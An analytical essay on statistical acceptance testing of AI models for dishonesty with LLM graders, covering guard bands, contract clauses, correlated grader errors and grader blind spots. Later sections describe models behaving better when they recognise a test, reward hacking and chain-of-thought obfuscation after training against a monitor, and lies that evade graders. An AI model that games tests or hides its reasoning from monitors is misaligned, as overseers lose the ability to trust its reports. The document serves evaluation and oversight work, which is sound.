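OIML describes the choice of limits as "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of a mistake, so statistics can't determine which row is right. A buyer choosing a model to advise patients will probably want guarded acceptance. A government that wants to cancel a contract over dishonesty should have clear evidence first, so guarded rejection makes more sense there.

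More testing doesn't make simple acceptance reliable at the threshold. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) proves, for a common measure of factory quality, that an item exactly at a fixed threshold passes about half the time even in very large samples. It proposes a guard band that shrinks as the sample grows. With an LLM grader, the band must also depend on the validation set, because grading more answers doesn't improve the estimates of a and b.

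Guard bands have begun to appear in AI testing. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) cites the same guide for a rule about a system that recognizes locations underground. The rule sets one error limit at half the rate expected from chance, but this safety factor is fixed and would not widen if the measurements were less certain.

The choice of rule also affects who will want to pay for better grading. Under guarded acceptance, increasing the number of honest validation answers from 400 to 4,000 raises the threshold from 4.1% to 4.6%. This mainly benefits the vendor, so the contract can let the vendor pay for the extra labels. Under guarded rejection, the buyer has more reason to pay.

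### Wording for a contract

A contract that only states "no more than 4% dishonest answers" leaves the decision rule open. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, defines a decision rule as one that describes how measurement uncertainty is accounted for, as *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) explains. Guidance from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), adds that simple acceptance criteria can't define a valid decision rule on their own. For the example, the clause might read:

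> The Model's rate of dishonest answers, as defined in Annex A, shall be less than 4% across the population of prompts described in Annex B. The Buyer shall draw 5,000 prompts at random from that population and keep them secret until the test ends. The grader, using the version and instructions stated in Annex C, shall label one answer to each prompt. Before the test, the Buyer shall estimate the grader's false-alarm rate from at least 400 honest answers by the Model, and its miss rate from at least 100 dishonest answers. The experts in Annex D shall provide the reference labels, and either party may pay to have more answers labelled. The Buyer shall accept the Model only if the share of flagged answers is below the threshold calculated under Annex E. The calculation shall allow for uncertainty in both error rates and give a Model exactly at the 4% limit about a 5% chance of acceptance. The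 Seller bears the risk that a Model within the limit fails because of this margin.

The clause states the 5% as a probability for a model at the limit because "consumer's risk" has other meanings. OIML uses the term for the chance that an item drawn from production is both bad and accepted, which depends on how many bad items the producer makes.

Secrecy matters because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates the effect for a 400-item audit of a system whose true failure rate, 6%, is over the limit. The system passes 0.2% of the time if it can't recognize the audit and 74% of the time if it always does.

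The buyer must also choose the grader before looking at these validation labels. Feng and colleagues point out that using the same labels to pick the best of several graders and to estimate its error rates raises the consumer's risk. The buyer should either pick the grader with separate labels or apply a stricter test.

Finally, the contract needs a rule for retests, since a vendor who can resubmit a bad model often enough will eventually get it accepted. *Conformance as a Distribution* simulated 24 rounds of recertification for systems, including some near the limit. When every round had the same error allowance, the chance of at least one wrong certificate was 23%. Halving the allowance after each round reduced that to 1% but also cut the average number of certificates from 16 to fewer than 4. A contract that allows one retest could set the consumer's risk at 2.5% for each attempt, which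 keeps the total at or below 5%.

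## Does using more graders solve the problem?

In all the plans so far, one grader labels each answer. Maisano and colleagues describe how makers of turbine blades and avionics often have several people inspect the same part. A buyer can cheaply do the same with LLM graders. Using three graders who err independently would undo most of the harm caused by a single grader's errors. But LLM graders tend to make mistakes on the same answers, so a panel of them helps much less.

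### Voting rules for independent graders

A panel needs a rule for combining its labels. Under a majority rule, an answer counts as dishonest if more than half of the graders flag it. Under an any-flag rule, a single flag is enough. (Maisano and colleagues call the any-flag rule unanimity, because an item passes only if every inspector passes it.) For three independent graders who all have error rates a and b, the panel's own rates are

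$$\text{majority:}\quad a_3 = 3a^2 - 2a^3, \qquad b_3 = 3b^2 - 2b^3$$

$$\text{any flag:}\quad a_3 = 1-(1-a)^3, \qquad b_3 = b^3$$

The table applies these to the example grader and the plan (300, 6). The last column shows how many answers would keep both risks at 5% after the buyer has adjusted the limit, calculated with the earlier normal approximation.

| Graders and rule | a | b | 1% model passes | 4% model passes | Answers needed |
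|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 2% | 20% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 730 |
| Three, majority | 0.12% | 10.4% | 96.5% | 7.1% | 310 |
| Three, any flag | 5.9% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1,030 |

Majority voting brings the operating characteristic (OC) curve close to that of a perfect grader. The any-flag rule, which counts an answer as dishonest if any grader flags it, catches nearly every dishonest answer but triples the false alarms. Even with an adjusted limit, a test using this rule requires more answers than a test with one grader.

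Maisano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They imagine five inspectors checking 3 garments from a lot of 15 and accepting the lot if at most one is defective. In their middle scenario, individual inspectors reject 6% to 30% of good garments and miss 5.5% to 44.5% of bad ones. By majority vote, the panel rejects only 4.3% of good garments and misses 6.7% of bad ones, so the OC curve stays close to the ideal. If one flag is enough to reject a garment, the panel rejects 66% of good garments and the curve is far from the ideal.

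They conclude that majority voting is robust even if nobody has measured the inspectors' error rates accurately, but this depends on the plan. Their plan tolerates one bad garment in three, so a false-alarm rate of 4.3% hardly matters. Under the plan (300, 6), a panel with that rate would pass a perfectly honest model only about 2% of the time.

The plan also determines whether it matters when the graders vote. They can vote on each answer, or each can count their own flags and reach a verdict on the model before they vote on the verdict. Maisano and colleagues found little difference between the two, but in the running example, three independent graders pass the 1% model 96.5% of the time if they vote on each answer and only 21% of the time if they vote on the verdict. In the second case, each grader's count includes so many false alarms that the grader usually rejects the model wrongly,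 so the majority usually does too.

### Rechecking only the flags

Majority voting by three graders on 310 answers takes 930 labels, more than the 730 that one grader would need. The buyer needs fewer labels if a second grader reads only the answers that the first one flagged, and an answer counts as dishonest only if both flag it. If both graders have the example error rates and err independently, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.04% (a²) and the miss rate rises to 36%. The buyer then needs about 430 answers, and the second grader reads about 12 of them for the 1% model or 22 for the 4% model. At five minutes each, a person could check even the 22 in under two hours.

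Rechecking also makes zero-failure plans usable. The buyer can raise the sample from 75 to 114 answers to make up for the additional dishonest answers that rechecking misses. A perfectly honest model then passes about 96% of the time, instead of 22% with one grader. A model that answers dishonestly 4% of the time passes about 5% of the time.

This works only if the second grader doesn't repeat the first one's false alarms. If half of each grader's false alarms fall on honest answers that both would flag, the honest model passes the plan (114, 0) only 31% of the time. The second grader should also work without knowing which answers the first one flagged, with some unflagged answers mixed in.

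### When graders make the same mistakes

Suppose that 15% of dishonest answers fool every grader, perhaps because they mislead by omission and the grading instructions cover only false statements. If each grader still misses 20% of dishonest answers in total, each must miss 5.9% of the remaining ones, and we assume those misses are independent. A majority vote of three graders then misses about 16% of dishonest answers, compared with 10.4% if all their errors were independent. If a single flag is enough to count an answer as dishonest, three graders miss 15.0% instead of 0.8%, and adding more graders cannot bring the rate below 15%.

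Shared false alarms do more harm. Suppose all three graders flag the same 1% of honest answers, such as awkwardly hedged replies, and each independently flags about another 1%. Each grader's false-alarm rate is still 2%, but the majority vote's rate is 1.03%, almost nine times the 0.12% it would be if all the graders' errors were independent.

| Three graders, majority rule | a | b | 1% model passes | 4% model passes | Answers needed |
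|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.12% | 10.4% | 96.5% | 7.1% | 310 |
| Shared misses | 0.12% | 15.9% | 97.3% | 10.1% | 340 |
| Shared misses and false alarms | 1.03% | 15.9% | 67.3% | 2.3% | 500 |

Even in the last row, the panel is better than one grader, which needs 730 answers. But a buyer who calculates the panel's error rates from those of its members would expect to reject a good model about 3% of the time and would actually reject it 33% of the time.

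### How many graders is a panel worth?

A common way to express this loss is the effective number of independent graders. If k graders have similar error rates and the average correlation between their errors is r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of one grader. The same variance would come from

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

independent graders. With r = 0, the panel is worth all k of its members, and with r = 1 it is worth one. However many graders the buyer adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/r. In the example with shared misses, the correlation between two graders' misses is 0.71, so for catching dishonest answers the three are worth about 1.2.

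*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r for nine LLMs from seven model families. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on three other datasets the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

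Even when all nine models gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between models to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since the average correlation was 0.39 for pairs from different families and about 0.44 for pairs from the same family.

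Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine LLMs on the same datasets. The comparison favors people, though, because the reference label is the human majority's answer. If most people make the same mistake, it is marked as correct, and models that avoid it appear to share an error. The estimate also treats people as interchangeable, which ignores any habits that particular raters have in common. Many items were also ambiguous, and at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000. Even on those 179, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent raters.

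The strongest current models seem to share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had LLMs choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, where the preferred response is known, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. When one model was wrong, another was wrong on the same pair 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

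Mixing in weaker models made the panel more independent but not reliably more accurate:

| Panel | Effective number, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All six and five small open models | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Hossain and colleagues write in their introduction that the mixed panel was the most accurate, but this is true only on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of 300 pairs about safety. The differences were 7 pairs on RewardBench and 10 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so both rankings are uncertain.

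The effective number measures how independent the graders are, not how good they are. Adding three graders that vote at random to the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok would raise it from 1.41 to 3.85, slightly more than adding the eight extra models did. The number can also rise while a panel's decisions become less reliable. This happened in one of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, where the reference labels increasingly went against responses that a biased group of graders favored. The correlation between votes fell, and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

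A buyer who calculates r should do so separately for honest and dishonest answers. If half of a validation set is dishonest, two example graders whose errors are independent within each class will still show an overall correlation of 0.08, because both make more errors on dishonest answers. The buyer should also use the number of answers as the sample size, so three votes on each of 300 answers are still a sample of 300. When Hossain and colleagues counted all ten graders' votes as separate observations, up to 28% of their comparisons became statistically significant as a result.

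### Evidence from fact-checking and rare defects

Judging honesty is a different task from judging whether sentences contradict each other or choosing the better response. Nobody seems to have checked honesty labels against a trusted reference to measure the errors that graders share. For example, Asad and colleagues compared four deception graders but had no reference labels.

The closest evidence comes from fact-checking. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made false versions by changing a number or a name. Three small LLMs then judged each claim without sources. Their misses correlated at 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. If each grader missed 20% of dishonest answers, a correlation of 0.40 would be consistent with about 9% fooling every grader and the majority missing 13%. The 15% in the earlier example is therefore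 somewhat pessimistic.

On false claims that GPT-4o could detect, all three models missed 15.9% of the changed numbers, about three times the rate expected from independent graders. They all missed 3.1% of the changed names, which is 18 times the expected rate. The choice of voting rule had the usual trade-off:

| False claims | Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | Majority | 42.7% | 41.9% |
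| Changed numbers | Any flag | 20.1% | 72.7% |
| Changed names | Majority | 11.9% | 36.1% |
| Changed names | Any flag | 3.5% | 60.6% |

When the same three models received a trusted source with each claim, their majority vote made no errors on these sets. These claims were easy to check because the source directly contradicted each change. Scientific claims were harder. A panel of larger models wrongly accepted 44 of 190 false ones, including 21 that all three models accepted. When the models could check each accepted claim against the published abstract, the panel accepted only 2. But having a source raised the small models' miss rate on self-contradictory claims from 1% to 14%, perhaps because they checked the claim against the source and overlooked the contradiction within it. Still, a buyer with a limited budget will probably gain more from giving one grader good sources than from adding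 two graders without them.

Majority voting does little to correct graders that are all lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested voting among 14 LLMs that graded feedback on student programs. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four models marked it invalid raised this to 30.9%, but also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. Most of the models had individual false-alarm rates below 4%, so if their errors had been independent, four or more would have wrongly rejected the same feedback in only about 0.3% of valid cases. The models must therefore have shared many of their false alarms as well. The researchers also needed human labels to determine that four was the best threshold.

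A panel of LLM graders can agree with people almost perfectly and still miss most defects. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes LLMs that checked sentence pairs from a grammar test. An LLM panel with three votes agreed with the human majority more often than a panel of five people did. But the LLM panel flagged only 1.7% of the pairs when 5.5% were defective, so it must have missed at least two thirds of the defects.

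Panels work well on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models was a better way to choose between 12 candidate answers to a reasoning problem than using a single model as a checker. Reasoning problems often have many possible wrong answers, so models that make mistakes independently tend to give different ones, and agreement is a good sign that an answer is right. But an honesty grader has only two labels, so any two graders who mislabel an answer give it the same wrong label.

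### Estimating error rates without reference labels

A panel seems to offer a way to avoid paying for reference labels. If two graders usually agree and a third often differs from both, the third is probably the least accurate. Dawid and Skene turned this idea into a statistical method in 1979. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority label as a first guess at the truth for each answer.
2. Estimate each grader's false-alarm and miss rates against those guesses.
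3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is dishonest, giving more weight to the graders who now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method assumes that graders err independently once the true label is fixed, so it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy even when the agreement comes from shared errors. For example, if 15% of the 4% model's dishonest answers always fool all three graders, those answers get three passes, as most honest ones do, and the method counts them as honest. It would estimate a dishonesty rate of about 3.4% and a miss rate of about 6%, when the real figures are 4% and 20%. Shared false alarms make the estimated dishonesty rate too high. If all three graders flag the same 1% of a perfectly honest model's answers, the method will estimate that the model is dishonest about 1% of the time.

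In Kohli's main test, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority vote. It closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent graders on any of the four datasets. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy, which requires reference labels, did no better.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, explain why better weights may not be enough. They construct a case with three graders in which a method that assumes independence assigns almost all the probability to the wrong label, even when given each grader's true error rates. They also prove that such a method can keep making errors at a fixed rate no matter how many graders are added, even if each one is better than chance. Their alternative, which models how the graders' votes depend on each other, outperformed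 the older methods on three tasks, including judging toxicity. But no method that uses only the votes can identify a particular dishonest answer that fooled every grader, because an honest answer can receive the same votes.

Some reference labels are therefore necessary. Jain and colleagues used human labels of five models' feedback to estimate each grader's error rates, then used those rates to estimate what share of other models' feedback was valid. The largest error in the estimated share was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. The method assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model it grades, even models that make the same mistakes as the grader.

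The simplest safe approach is to treat the whole panel as one grader. The buyer fixes the graders and the voting rule, runs the validation set through the panel, and compares the panel's final labels with the reference labels. This measures a and b for the panel as a whole, including the effect of shared errors, so the corrections and pass rules for a single grader still apply. However, the buyer needs many labels to confirm a very low false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that a panel's rate is below the 0.12% calculated for independent graders, the buyer would need the panel to grade about 2,500 honest answers without a false alarm.

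## What if the grader shares the blind spots of the model under test?

A buyer who applies a grader's error rates from a validation set to an acceptance test has to assume that the grader judges the tested model's answers as accurately as it judged the validation set. The assumption fails if the model tends to give the kind of dishonest answer that the grader misses.

A grader can miss a model's errors because it shares the model's false beliefs. With no source to check, a grader judges answers by what it learned in training. If a model confidently gives the wrong year for a treaty, a grader that learned the same wrong year will mark the answer right. The model hasn't lied if it believes the date, but a test of calibration will understate its overconfidence. A grader's false belief can also hide a lie. If a model knows that a health myth is false but confirms it to please a user, a grader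 that believes the myth will pass the answer.

Similar writing styles can also cause grading errors. Developers train many models on similar text and reward similar-sounding answers, so a grader may rate a tested model's evasive replies highly because they resemble its own writing. The test then counts a polished reply as honest even though it doesn't fully answer the question.

In both cases the miss rate depends on the grader and the tested model together, so a rate measured on other models' answers may be wrong for this one.

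### A worked example

Suppose a grader never raises a false alarm and misses only 5% of ordinary lies. However, it misses 90% of one particular type, such as false assurances that a task is finished, and this type makes up 30% of the tested model's lies. The grader's miss rate for this model is

$$b = 0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 90\% = 30.5\%$$

If the validation set contains only ordinary lies, the buyer will measure b as 5% and expect the 4% model to pass the plan (300, 6) about 6% of the time. It actually passes about 27% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't reveal the problem, because the buyer divides the flagged rate of 2.78% by 0.95 instead of 0.695 and gets an estimate of 2.9%. The result depends on how many of the model's lies fall in the blind spot:

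| Share of lies in the blind spot | True miss rate | 4% model passes | Average corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 6% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 60% | 56% | 72% | 1.9% |

A larger sample makes things worse because it shrinks the safety margin but leaves the bias unchanged. With 5,000 graded answers, a 4% limit and a corrected threshold that treats a = 0 and b = 5% as exact, the model in the third row passes 99% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

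Blind spots can also reverse the ranking of two models. If a model lied in 3% of its answers and told only ordinary lies, the grader would flag 2.85% of its answers, slightly more than it flags for the model in the third row, which lies in 4%.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

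*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models share errors. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure counts all the failing models on a question rather than pairs of models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60%.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models more accurate than itself. A grader of this kind marks an answer right if it gives the same answer itself, whether or not both are wrong:

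$$\text{measured accuracy} = P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{both wrong, same answer})$$

To see how the errors change, suppose a grader is right on 80% of questions and gives the same wrong answer as the tested model 60% of the time when both are wrong. The overlaps in the second column are invented for illustration.

| Model's true accuracy | Share of its errors on which the grader is also wrong | Measured accuracy | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right |
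|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 74% | 7% | 30% |
| 90% | 70% | 81% | 14% | 42% |

The grader has different error rates for the two models, and a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 7. It wrongly rejects twice as large a share of the better model's right answers as of the weaker model's, because the better model is often right where the grader is wrong. In an honesty test, the same problem could hurt a vendor with a new, well-informed model. If an older grader flags true statements that contradict its outdated knowledge, the false-alarm rate rises only for that model, and even a one-point rise greatly lowers a good model's chance of passing.

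### Do graders favor models that resemble them?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this by having nine graders mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from listed options and once in its own words. The graders saw only the free-text answers, without a key, and marked them right or wrong. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the grader.

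Their similarity measure, κ_p, has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but defines observed and expected agreement differently. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer if each draws an option according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is that chance for two independent models that match the originals' average probabilities on the right option and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. For example, if two models each put 50% on the right option of a ten-option question, their expected agreement is 28%. If they actually agree 50% of the time, κ_p is 0.31.

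All nine graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Accuracy could explain this pattern, since accurate models also tend to resemble one another. But after the researchers controlled for the tested model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the grader. It was weakest for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the larger graders.

In the paper's most striking example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If free-text accuracy followed the same order, a grader with the same pair of error rates for both models could produce these scores only if it accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. It is much more likely that the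 grader's error rates differed between the two models, as Mistral Large's did for Gemma and Qwen in Fiedler's experiment.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They acknowledge that their results are correlational, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable. Their graders are also old now, but Hossain and colleagues found high error correlations among the leading models of 2026, so there is no reason to think the problem has gone away.

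### Self-preference and real quality

The extreme case is a model that grades its own answers. Many studies have found that models rate their own answers above others' answers, but this preference isn't a grading error if the model's answers are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a grader gives its own answers with a trusted judgment of the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias.

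*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates two errors in contests between a grader's answer and another model's. Write w for the share of contests that the grader's own answer deserves to win, u for the share of undeserved wins it awards itself when it should lose, and v for the share of deserved wins it denies itself. The net bias is

$$\text{bias} = (1-w)\,u - w\,v$$

These errors can cancel, just as false alarms and misses can. With w = 70%, u = 40% and v = 17%, the net bias is almost zero, yet the grader awards itself 40% of the contests it should lose. The paper argues that u is the quantity to monitor. In an acceptance test, the closest equivalent is the share of its own lies that the grader misses, which a buyer can't learn from an average score.

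Excluding the tested model from the grading may not remove the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that LLM graders gave higher scores than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text that was more predictable to the grader. This held whether or not the grader had written the text. Self-preference therefore seems to be largely a preference for familiar writing, so a grader could be too lenient with any model that writes in a similar style.

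Most of this research measures correctness or general quality, not honesty. It is good evidence that a grader's error rate depends on which model it grades, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how much that rate will differ between models when the grader is judging lies.

### A statistical model of grader bias

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has published a way to estimate such differences. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use a regression that separates how strict a grader is in general, how well a tested model does in general, and how the grader treats that particular model. Their examples use scores from 1 to 10, but the framework also covers yes-or-no outcomes. For honesty labels it would be

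$$\log\frac{P(\text{flag})}{1-P(\text{flag})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{grader, model}}$$

The last term is the important one here. Suppose experts and an LLM grader label the same answers from two models:

| Share of answers flagged | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| By experts | 4% | 8% |
| By the LLM grader | 6% | 5% |
| By the LLM grader, if it treated both models alike | 6% | 12% |

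For model A, the grader's odds of flagging an answer are about 1.5 times the experts' odds. At the same ratio, the grader would have flagged 12% of model B's answers, but it flagged only 5%. The regression attributes this shortfall to the grader–model term. A buyer who looked only at the grader's average strictness would miss the shortfall, because the grader flagged 5.5% of all answers and the experts flagged 6%.

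The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term, which matters because grader–model terms need a lot of data. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated scores from a person and two LLM graders. Each LLM grader seems to favor the model from its own family, but the ranges partly overlap, and Dubois and colleagues note that a firmer conclusion would need more answers. All of the paper's examples are simulated, so it includes no measurements of real graders. It also describes a hierarchical version, which improves the estimate for a grader with few labels by using information from similar graders.

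A buyer would need to make two changes. The first is to fit the regression above separately to the answers that experts called dishonest and those they called honest, which gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each pair. The regression currently compares total flags, so extra false alarms can hide extra misses. The second is to choose a stricter standard for ignoring small effects. The paper mentions a common convention that treats shifts of up to 0.18 on the logarithmic scale as negligible, but shifts within that limit can move a 4% flagged rate anywhere from 3.4% to 4.8%.

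### Models trained against a grader

Vendors can create blind spots by training a model against a grader, because the training discourages lies that the grader catches and rewards those it misses. Suppose this training removes nine tenths of the ordinary lies of the 4% model in the worked example, but none of its blind-spot lies. The model's true rate falls to about 1.5%, but four fifths of its remaining lies are in the blind spot, so the grader's miss rate, b, rises to 74%. A buyer who still assumes that b is 5% will estimate a dishonesty rate of 0.4%. The model has improved and appears to meet a 1% limit easily, but its true rate is still above that limit.

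The same can happen to human graders, as Wen and colleagues found when their raters' miss rates rose after training. For LLM graders, Google published a useful case in October 2026. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) explain that a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well.

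Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

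If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A grader that flagged only the mentioned shortcuts would have flagged 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and so would have reported a 10% improvement even though shortcuts had increased by 26%.

This is one small run, but Google compared it with a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning. The hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant there, so the penalty probably caused the change in the first run. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

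A vendor may weaken a grader that reads a model's reasoning even without training on that reasoning. In small artificial tasks, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalizing a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning.

Such training can also happen by mistake and more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehavior look like an accident, and that later models could partly inherit the problem if developers use the affected models' reasoning to start training them. A buyer should ask which graders a vendor used in training, whether any of them read the reasoning, and whether earlier models in the same line were accidentally trained this way.

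### Remedies and what they miss

Kim and colleagues recommend using trusted answers to measure the error rates of each grader–model pair. In an acceptance test, this means having experts label the tested model's own answers. In the worked example, 30 dishonest answers are enough to reveal the blind spot. The grader would miss five or more of them less than 2% of the time if b were 5%, but 97% of the time if b were 30.5%. But experts would have to label about 750 random answers from the 4% model to find 30 dishonest ones.

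A buyer with that many labels can instead use PPI++, the weighted form of prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need b. The blind spot then only makes the LLM grades less useful. In the example, it lowers the largest possible reduction in human labels from about 19-fold to about threefold.

Planting lies in the validation set is a weaker check than having experts label the model's own answers, even if the tested model writes the lies, because the person designing the plants may never think of the type of lie the grader misses. Expert labeling still misses lies that fool the experts and types too rare to appear in the sample. If a type makes up 3% of the model's lies, a sample of 30 dishonest answers has about a 40% chance of containing none of that type.

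Giving the grader evidence that the tested model didn't have, such as a source document or the customer's file, lets it check the answer against that evidence instead of relying on its own beliefs. That is why the small graders in JuryProbe stopped making errors on altered claims once they had a source. Suppose half of the blind-spot lies in the example contradict a document, and the grader misses only 5% of those. Its miss rate falls from 30.5% to about 18%, and the 4% model passes about 13% of the time instead of 27%. The documents don't help with the other half, which might be misleading omissions, or claims about what the model did or intended, which no document covers. If the source is wrong, the grader will also flag true answers.

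The model's written reasoning can supply some of this missing evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report that a grader that reads the reasoning can catch reward hacking far better than one that sees only actions and outputs. But that advantage can shrink quickly under the wrong training, as the Google case shows, so the buyer should treat clean reasoning as weak evidence of honesty.

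The buyer can check some claims without a grader's judgment. If a model says it ran the tests, sent the email or refunded the customer, software can look for the event in a log that the model can't edit. If it says a program works, the buyer can run the program. The results don't depend on what a grader believes or how fluently the model writes. But these checks cover only the events the log records and the behavior the buyer tests. Even when they show that a claim is false, they don't show whether the model knew it was, so the buyer still needs the belief checks described earlier to tell a lie from a mistake.

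Using a grader from another company is the easiest remedy to arrange, but probably the weakest. When two models both get a question on Helm wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time, and Kim and colleagues estimate that this rate is only about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company than for otherwise similar models from different companies. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer should instead test candidate graders on questions with known answers and choose one that is accurate and seldom repeats the tested model's errors.

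The second grader is most useful for finding answers that people should read. Suppose the grader in the worked example grades 5,000 answers from the 4% model. Of these, 200 are lies, and the grader misses about 61 of them. A second grader with a = 2% and b = 20%, whose misses are independent of the first's, would flag about 49 of those 61 lies, along with 96 honest answers. Experts would need to read only about 145 answers to discover the first grader's serious blind spot.

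Real graders won't be that independent, and some errors are common to every model. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong out of more than 12,000. For 1.6% of the Colombian law questions, none of the models gave the right answer. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys. Where the key is right, changing the grader wouldn't help, and the buyer would need a source or an expert to find the error.
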